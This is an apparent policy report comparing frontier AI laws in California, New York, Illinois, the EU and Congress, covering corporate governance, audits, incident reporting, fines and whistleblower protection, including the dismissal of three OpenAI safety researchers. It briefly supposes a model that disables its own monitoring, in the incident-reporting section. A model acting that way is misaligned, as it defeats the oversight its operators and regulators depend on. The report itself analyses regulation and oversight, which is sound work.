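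The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' careers support this view. The chair runs a global health charity, and the others are the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. They may be very willing to say no, but they would depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

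Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI. OpenAI's conditions are stricter on paper because they exclude investors' returns from consideration on safety questions. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a model who owns no shares cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that threshold is about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

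### Two resignations

A company's charter and share classes provide little evidence of how it handles bad news. Some of the public evidence comes from people who have left the company.

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate does not address Coxon's charge about the company's conduct.

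David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, as Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI handled safety findings, so his testimony deserves attention, but it can't measure the culture of a whole company. In a company of 5,000 where 99 percent of employees trust the managers, 50 don't, and any of them might resign in public. Employees who stay may have reasons to keep quiet, such as valuable shares or, at OpenAI, the dismissal of three safety researchers that October. OpenAI's general assurance is no easier to check than Robinson's complaint. A published annual survey of employees, answered anonymously, would be much better evidence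 than either.

### What the laws require of management

As enacted, California's SB 53 devotes one line to governance. A large developer's framework must describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", meaning the other subjects in the framework. The company does not have to give anyone the power to overrule the chief executive. A framework under which the chief executive reads a risk assessment and then decides alone would probably comply.

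The act requires a large developer to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. Directors would then find it hard to claim they hadn't been told about a reported danger.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, as Cooley noted. The amended law requires only a detailed description of internal governance. Illinois has partly revived the earlier idea. From 2028, an outside auditor must assess a large developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" (Illinois General Assembly). No other provision of the framework section requires a company to designate anyone, so an auditor could report that nobody is in charge without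 finding that the company has broken the law.

New York will also collect information on who owns each large developer. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a private company must list everyone with an interest of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must list only those with 50 percent or more. It is unclear how this rule applies to Anthropic's founders' share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. If "interest" means a financial stake, Anthropic might have no owner to list.

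The EU Code is much more specific. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement for each. A signatory that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its models' risks, can presume it has met the commitment.

| Responsibility | What the people responsible do | Arrangement in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
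| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, with no responsibility for research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

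At banks, the people who take a risk have to manage it, but others judge how well they do so. At NASA, program managers both managed the risks and judged their own performance.

The Code's risk officer still has less power than the authority that the Columbia board recommended. Samwald and colleagues give this executive the job of supporting and monitoring, but no veto over a release. The budget is also less independent, because the Code requires oversight of the people, money, information and computing power provided to risk staff but does not protect their budget from the executives whose work they check. A signatory can also choose a different arrangement and argue that it works as well, and small companies can use simpler ones.

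Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what one looks like: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, pay and promotion don't reward recklessness, and anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns. Other examples concern whistleblowing and retaliation. No single example is compulsory, and some are hard to interpret. For instance, the Code treats active use of internal reporting channels as a good sign, but a sudden rise in reports could mean that staff trust the channel more or that the company has become more dangerous.

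### Abolishing a safeguard

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that a safety committee can stop any release. On May 3, 2027, the board abolishes the committee and revises the framework to match. The company releases a new model on May 12.

SB 53 does not prevent this. It gives the company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public may not learn of the change until June 2, three weeks after the release. New York has the same rule, and so does Illinois, apparently from 2027, a year before its framework duty begins.

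It is unclear which framework binds the company between May 3 and June 2. The company would say the new framework took effect when the board adopted it. The attorney general could reply that a company must comply with the framework it has published, which still promises a committee. The rule against misleading statements might also apply if the company left the old text on its website with no warning, although that rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

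A developer could realistically change its safety policy shortly before a launch. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the security standard for its next level of models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard on May 22. Anthropic published the change promptly, but SB 53's rule would have let it wait until June 13.

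The 30-day rule still puts the change and the reason for it on the public record, so employees, investors and journalists can compare the stated reason with what the company does next. A company could face a penalty for giving a materially false reason, but not for giving a true but poor one, such as wanting to release models faster. The rule may also discourage companies from promising a committee in the first place.

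Under the EU Code, the company must send the AI Office the unredacted new framework and an explanation of the change within five business days of the framework's approval. In this example, the deadline is May 10, two days before the release. The public might never see the new framework, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company would still have to assign risk oversight to a suitable body, but that body could be the board's audit committee, which might have no power to stop a release.

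OpenAI would have the most trouble abolishing such a committee, because the attorneys general made its committee a condition of the restructuring and OpenAI must notify them before making significant governance changes. The states could impose these conditions under charity law only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so they could not do the same to Anthropic, Google or Meta. But a legislature could also require advance notice. If SB 53 required companies to publish a weakened framework 30 days before it took effect, with an exception for emergencies, the board in this example could not have released the model under the weakened framework until June.

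### Whether a law can reach culture

A company may produce excellent documents to comply with a law without changing its habits. The law can require a channel for reporting concerns, but it can't make managers listen to what staff report. If good survey results count toward compliance, managers also have a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

Boeing, for example, had a written safety management system when an expert panel examined the company. Congress had ordered the review after two crashes of the 737 MAX. In February 2024, the panel reported that senior managers and the rest of the company had very different views of its safety culture. The panel's work also shows that outsiders can find such a problem. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people, and the interviews could reveal problems missing from the documents.

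Inspections of safety culture are routine in the American nuclear industry. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The operator's own review found that managers had put production ahead of safety. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its inspections in 2006. When inspectors find a fault, they now also consider whether it came from problems such as ignored warnings or rushed decisions. If a plant's performance is poor enough, the commission can ask for an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture or carry out its own.

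Coaching is less useful when inspectors start from a real fault and work back to its causes. Some evidence supports the underlying idea. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at nearly all American nuclear plants and found that plants with better safety cultures tended to do better on several measures of performance at the time. The evidence for a link with later performance was weaker.

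AI regulators could apply the same method to each incident by asking who had noticed a warning sign, whom they had told and what happened next. The current rules don't require this. California's reporting form requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident. The EU Code requires a root cause analysis, but focuses on the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and the safeguards that failed. A company could complete that analysis without mentioning that an engineer had predicted the failure a month earlier.

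### How far the laws reach into management

| Law | Who can stop a decision | Abolishing a promised safeguard | Safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe internal governance and follow the description | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | No general duty; directors must see staff's safety reports |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53, but described in detail | As in SB 53 | Nothing, unless regulations add a duty |
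| SB 315 | As in SB 53, from 2028, with an auditor's assessment of senior staff's authority | As in SB 53, apparently from 2027 | No general duty |
| EU Code | Meet a standard for dividing responsibility, with some choice of arrangement | Send the change and the reasons to the AI Office within five business days; keep some form of oversight | Promote a healthy risk culture, with examples but no fixed test |
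| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

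## How regulators find out what happens inside a company

The expert panel that reviewed Boeing could interview more than 250 people because Congress had ordered the review. Under the three state AI laws, in California, New York and Illinois, officials don't go into a company to ask questions. They rely mainly on what a company publishes or sends to the state, and on the rule that a large developer must follow its own framework.

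### Promises that become enforceable

Suppose two companies each have $3 billion in yearly revenue. Company A's framework promises a background check on every employee before giving them access to unreleased weights. Company B's framework describes encryption and access logs but doesn't mention vetting. In 2027, each company gives 40 unchecked employees access to its unreleased weights, and one of the 40 sells a copy. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from Company A for breaking its framework, but can't seek one from Company B on that ground because its framework didn't promise any vetting.

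*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) caps the penalty at $1 million "per violation" but doesn't define a violation, so it is unclear whether Company A's limit for 40 missing checks would be $1 million or $40 million.

Company B still has to say something about insiders, because the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". If it left that subject out, the attorney general could sue it for publishing an incomplete framework. But vetting is only one way to deal with insiders, and access logs are another. New York's requirement to describe security "in detail" gives that state a slightly better argument against a framework that gives few specifics. Company B could also violate the law if its chief executive falsely told a conference that it checks everyone with access to weights, since the law prohibits misleading statements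 about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. The rule works better than this incentive suggests because the large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the act's findings. The act made those existing promises binding, and a company that wants to drop one has to publish the change and a justification.

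Outsiders can easily check a promise to publish something. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. If the commitment is part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking it violates that law. Outsiders could not have noticed Company A's missing background checks this way.

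### What the authorities receive

| Information | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | New York's new AI oversight office; Illinois's emergency management agency; the public sees a list of companies | The same two agencies, which can fine a company for false information |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and the agencies in New York and Illinois | No one automatically, since the underlying assessment stays with the company |
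| Incident reports | The same agencies, and the attorney general in Illinois | The agencies review them and can compare them with reports from the public |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | The public, the agency and the attorney general, all with redactions | The auditor, who sees unredacted material |
| Documents on request (EU) | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The AI Office, which can also have experts test the model |

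In New York and Illinois, a company registers by giving its names, addresses, large owners and three contacts, so the state knows whom to contact. It renews this statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Neither law expressly requires a list of the company's models, but both let the agency decide what else the form must contain, so either agency could ask for one. California has no registration requirement.

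The summaries are more informative, but the company chooses what goes into them. New York has somewhat more control than California over when the summaries arrive, because under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* a company needs the oversight office's agreement to use any schedule other than the three-month one. Unlike SB 53, the act also expressly lets officials pass the summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One state could then notice that a company had told another state something different.

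A drafting error may weaken the confidentiality of New York's summaries. The act exempts reports on internal use from public-records requests if companies make them under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably disregard the mistake, though a journalist could try to use it to get the reports.

Deadlines for incident reports differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from discovery, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose logs on March 1 strongly suggest that a model has disabled its monitoring in a way that meets the definition of an incident, and investigators confirm this on March 21. A report could be due in New York and Illinois by March 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 21 and had until April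 5. Investigating slowly could therefore give a company more time in California but not in the other two states.

The public will learn little from these reports. Each state publishes only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out most details to keep a company anonymous.

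New York is hiring staff to review what companies submit. Its AI oversight office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it, EconoTimes reported. A new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers from around New York at the center (張 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). Those researchers could say publicly that a framework is too weak, but the act doesn't expressly give the state the power to reject one for that reason.

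### What the Illinois auditor judges

From January 1, 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

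Lawyers disagree about what the auditor should judge. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of models' risks and the measures against them. Cooley likewise expects that companies will have to show that their safeguards work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, refers to an annual compliance audit.

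The statute supports Latham & Watkins's reading. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The auditor can recommend improvements to the company's processes for complying, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

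In the example above, an auditor visiting Company A should find the 40 missing background checks but could give Company B a clean report.

Compliance and safety aren't completely separate. A framework has to cover how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model, and an auditor might reasonably decide that a ten-minute meeting was not the review the framework described. An auditor assessing internal controls could also conclude that the person in charge of safety has too little authority.

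The words "this Section" also limit the audit to section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries and the rule against misleading statements. Incident reporting is in section 15 and whistleblower protection is in section 20, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported its incidents or punished someone for speaking up. The auditor may still come across such failures, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

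The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the Illinois act still lets the company redact trade secrets and security details. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so an investigator with a subpoena could ask for it later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

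A bad report doesn't necessarily stop a release. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically block a model that had not passed independent safety tests, 張 reported.

### Requests for documents in the EU

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep on its models and any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can use Article 92 to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. It can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers alone.

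These powers are broad, but they depend on the duties the Act imposes. The Act requires providers to protect models with systemic risk against theft, so the Commission could ask Company B who has access to its weights and whether anyone has vetted those people. It would have more trouble demanding a list of unpublished training methods, because the Act doesn't require a company to protect those. And if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover a model that a company never sells, the Commission could not use these powers to check how the company uses that model.

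Signatories to the Code of Practice also send the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports without waiting for a request.

### Fines compared with revenue

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $3 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.03% |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation | 0.03% |
| | $3 million for each later one | 0.1% |
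| RAISE Act as first signed | $10 million for a first violation | 0.3% |
| | $30 million for each later one | 1% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $90 million |

A company with $3 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every three hours. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of revenue. New York's original fines were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but even those would have been well below the EU's maximum.

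Penalties for many violations could add up to a larger sum. But New York and Illinois set a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for companies that fail to register, and they set no daily penalty for breaking a framework, so a court might well treat a year of breaking one as a single violation.

A $1 million fine is unlikely to make a company keep a promise to delay a release if the delay would cost it $50 million in sales. The publicity might, and so might other lawsuits that a finding against the company could encourage. A modest fine makes more sense for a late report than for a decision to ignore a safety threshold, yet the state laws set the same maximum fine for both.

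### Enforcement so far

New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so the enforcement record to date comes from California. In August 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

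California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and misled people about it, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

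Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as health or safety, and it has no compute threshold, list of reportable incidents or $1 million cap. California cities and counties used it against companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2019 three of those companies agreed to pay $305 million. But the doctrine is vague, so a company can't tell in advance what it requires, and a court may decide that it doesn't apply to software testing.

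The case depended heavily on information from outside SB 53's reporting system. A state official had told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report. The public knew about the attack because the companies disclosed it, and the state could demand documents because its attorney general already had subpoena power. The attorney general might not learn of a secret theft or an abandoned safeguard unless an employee spoke up.

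### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for deception almost certainly qualifies, but a data-center technician who notices an unlocked server cage might not. Contractors don't qualify, however close they are to the work, though a federal bill would protect them. The staff of outside evaluators don't qualify under SB 53 either.

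A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a policy or contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers.

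Because of that second ground, a weak framework also weakens whistleblower protection. An engineer at Company A who reports the missing background checks is reporting a violation, since the company broke its framework. An engineer at Company B who reports the same facts is not reporting a violation, and would be protected only with good reason to believe that the lack of vetting created a danger of catastrophe.

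Suppose a safety researcher writes to the attorney general on March 1 saying that her company skipped a promised assessment, and on March 20 her manager fires her for missing deadlines. If she sues, she must first show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Records showing that it fired other people who missed as many deadlines might meet that standard, but a plausible reason alone would not. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

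A large developer must send monthly updates on the investigation to any employee who reports through its anonymous internal channel, so it needs a system that can message employees without knowing their names. The attorney general will publish combined, anonymous information each year about the reports that covered employees make to the state.

Retaliation is not on SB 53's list of violations that carry the $1 million penalty. An employee who faces retaliation has to bring the case or find an agency that will.

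### How other whistleblower laws compare

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues |
| California's general law, Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Government agencies, certain managers and colleagues |
| SB 315, section 20 | The same group as SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus the state's emergency management agency |
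| Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, as amended by SB 315 | All employees | Not specified for violations of SB 315 |
| New York's general law, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The employer, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

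Illinois copied most of California's section but left out the provisions on the burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary orders. California's SB 53 requires the same anonymous channel as Illinois, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's channel as going beyond California's.

Illinois's more unusual change is to its general Whistleblower Act. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of SB 315. The new clause doesn't say who must receive the disclosure, though earlier clauses in the same section name recipients such as a government agency or a supervisor. Read literally, the new clause would protect an employee who told an auditor, an outside evaluator or even a newspaper. A company would argue that lawmakers can't have meant to protect the publication of its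 secrets. The clause also covers only violations, so an employee who reported a serious danger that broke no rule would have to rely on one of the narrower clauses.

SB 315 may also contain a mistake that affects whistleblowers. It exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about other laws. Other exemptions might still keep these reports private.

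New York's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap lawmakers left when they cut the RAISE Act's whistleblower section. It also covers individual contractors, which SB 53 does not.

The EU directive is the most protective of these laws on paper. Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to reports of violations of the Act. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. The worker may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

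### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

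The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both accounts on October 9. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

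OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies" on handling sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quoted the company as describing a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had shared.

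The three would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, at least if they worked in California, because their jobs involved monitoring and investigating dangerous model behavior. But METR is a private nonprofit, and SB 53's new section does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. If a researcher disclosed information only to METR, the section would not protect that disclosure, even if the information was true and showed a serious danger. The section would protect a researcher who sent the same information to the attorney general, provided that it revealed such a danger or a violation.

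California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, might add some protection. It covers reports of a violation of any state or federal law, even when making such reports is part of the employee's job, which matters for someone in Korbak's position. It also prohibits retaliation against people whom an employer suspects of having gone to the authorities or being about to. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53. But like SB 53, it covers only reports to public bodies and people inside the company, so it doesn't clearly protect a disclosure to METR either.

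The outcome would therefore depend on facts that neither side has made public. If one of the researchers had first told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its framework, and that complaint contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. It could try to show that it had dismissed other people for similar breaches. If nobody complained to a manager or an official, and OpenAI didn't suspect that anyone would, its reasons for the dismissals might hardly matter under these two laws. It is also uncertain what OpenAI had authorized the researchers to share, and whether its procedures for dealing with METR were clear enough to follow.

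OpenAI has good reason to control what information leaves the company. A safety researcher who sends out a training method has leaked a research secret, whatever the motive, and an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than OpenAI's. But METR published one of the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, and evaluators can't produce such reports if employees are afraid to answer their questions. A legislature could protect employees who give an evaluator truthful information about the subject their company hired it to examine. The company could still punish employees for sending its secrets to anyone else.

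## Other laws and proposals that could cover what is left

An AI company can fire an employee who sends its secrets to an outsider, and can also sue under trade-secret law. That law is much older than the frontier AI acts and applies regardless of the size of the models a company trains. Export controls, securities law and negligence law also apply regardless of model size, and they cover some of what the AI laws leave out.

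### Theft and exports

Stealing a trade secret for someone's economic benefit is a federal crime that carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Since 2016, the owner has also been able to sue in federal court. These laws protect a training method in a notebook as well as a file of model weights, but they do not require the owner to guard either.

Trade secret laws do give the owner a reason to protect its information. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a company that left its training recipe on an open drive could lose its case. But winning a lawsuit is worth little against a thief in a country that won't cooperate. The company also has no legal claim over the danger to everyone else, so that danger doesn't add to its incentive.

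Federal trade-secret law also protects whistleblowers from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to an evaluator such as METR, which is neither, and it doesn't stop the company from firing the whistleblower.

Export controls apply before anyone has stolen anything. A company needs a license to send controlled technology to certain countries, or to share it with some foreign nationals in an American office. The controls cover technology for making advanced chips, so a company that designs its own may need a license before it puts certain engineers on the project. Methods for training language models have generally not been on the control list. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added to the list the unpublished weights of models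 trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Export controls also mainly cover what a company sends out, so if a hacker copies a file, the hacker is generally the one making the unlicensed export.

### Investors and accident victims

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule applies to Alphabet and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November.

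Suppose intruders copy the weights of a listed company's best model, and the company decides on Monday, April 12, 2027, that the theft is material. It would have to disclose the theft publicly by Friday, April 16, unless the US attorney general found that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. If nobody had been hurt, none of the three state AI laws would require the company to report the theft, even confidentially.

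The rule is limited because it is designed to protect investors. A research secret worth $2 billion is less than 0.1 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company, so the company might reasonably decide that losing it isn't material, even if the thief is a hostile government. Listed companies must also describe each year how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk, but the boards don't have to oversee it in any particular way. Private companies don't have to disclose any of this.

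Negligence law covers the widest range of risks but applies last, after the harm is done. A company that carelessly injures someone has to pay for the harm, whether the carelessness was in vetting, security or the use of an unreleased model. Under a well-known test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, skipping a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the harm. If better access controls cost $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft that does $4 billion of harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, they prevent an expected $40 million of harm a year, so a company that skips them is careless under this test.

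Proving this in court would be much harder. The victim would have to show that the attackers used this company's model and that better controls would have stopped the theft. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, and they usually don't compensate purely financial losses. The incentive is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company with $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has reason to ignore nine-tenths of that harm when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

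### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part from the time they take steps to start a training run, and hand over materials on request. Section 4(c) sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for deploying without complying. A company that kept its model to itself and refused to hand over the weights would therefore owe the fine, provided the government knew about the model. Kwon and Casper conclude that nothing enforces the bill's rules on purely internal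 systems, because its ban on deployment doesn't cover a model that stays in the developer's custody, but they overlook the fine for refusing to take part.

However, the bill is mostly about models. Its definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any system that departs from its operators' rules, but the definition guides what the department studies. The bill would not require developers to report such events, vet staff or secure their networks. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed the referral to committee as the bill's latest action in June 2026. A broader Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn's office contains a title whose section headings match the bill's.

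On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which, like the state laws, was built around the company's own framework. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire licensed private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their job would have been broader than that of the auditors Illinois requires. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office describes continuing assessments of whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

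The draft's frontier rules developed into a separate bill, which Jay Obernolte's office announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial test. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months. This is closer to the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company must still meet the compute test. A laboratory with billions from investors but $20 million in revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, though it would become a large developer much sooner than under the state laws.

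The bill would close several gaps in those laws. It would count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The April theft would be reportable, and the Hugging Face attack probably would be too. The definition doesn't exclude trivial cases, though. The bill would also require the framework to cover any decision to use a model internally, not only "extensive" use.

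Companies would also have less freedom to choose their own standards, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier, who would assess their governance as well as their safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

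The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could permit a great deal of danger. A model with $40 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a private firm would have to decide.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and violating one could cost $10 million a day. Other violations, such as a company breaking its framework, could cost $1 million a day.

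Research secrets would still not be covered, because the security item mentions only weights and stealing a training method would not count as an incident. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less compute.

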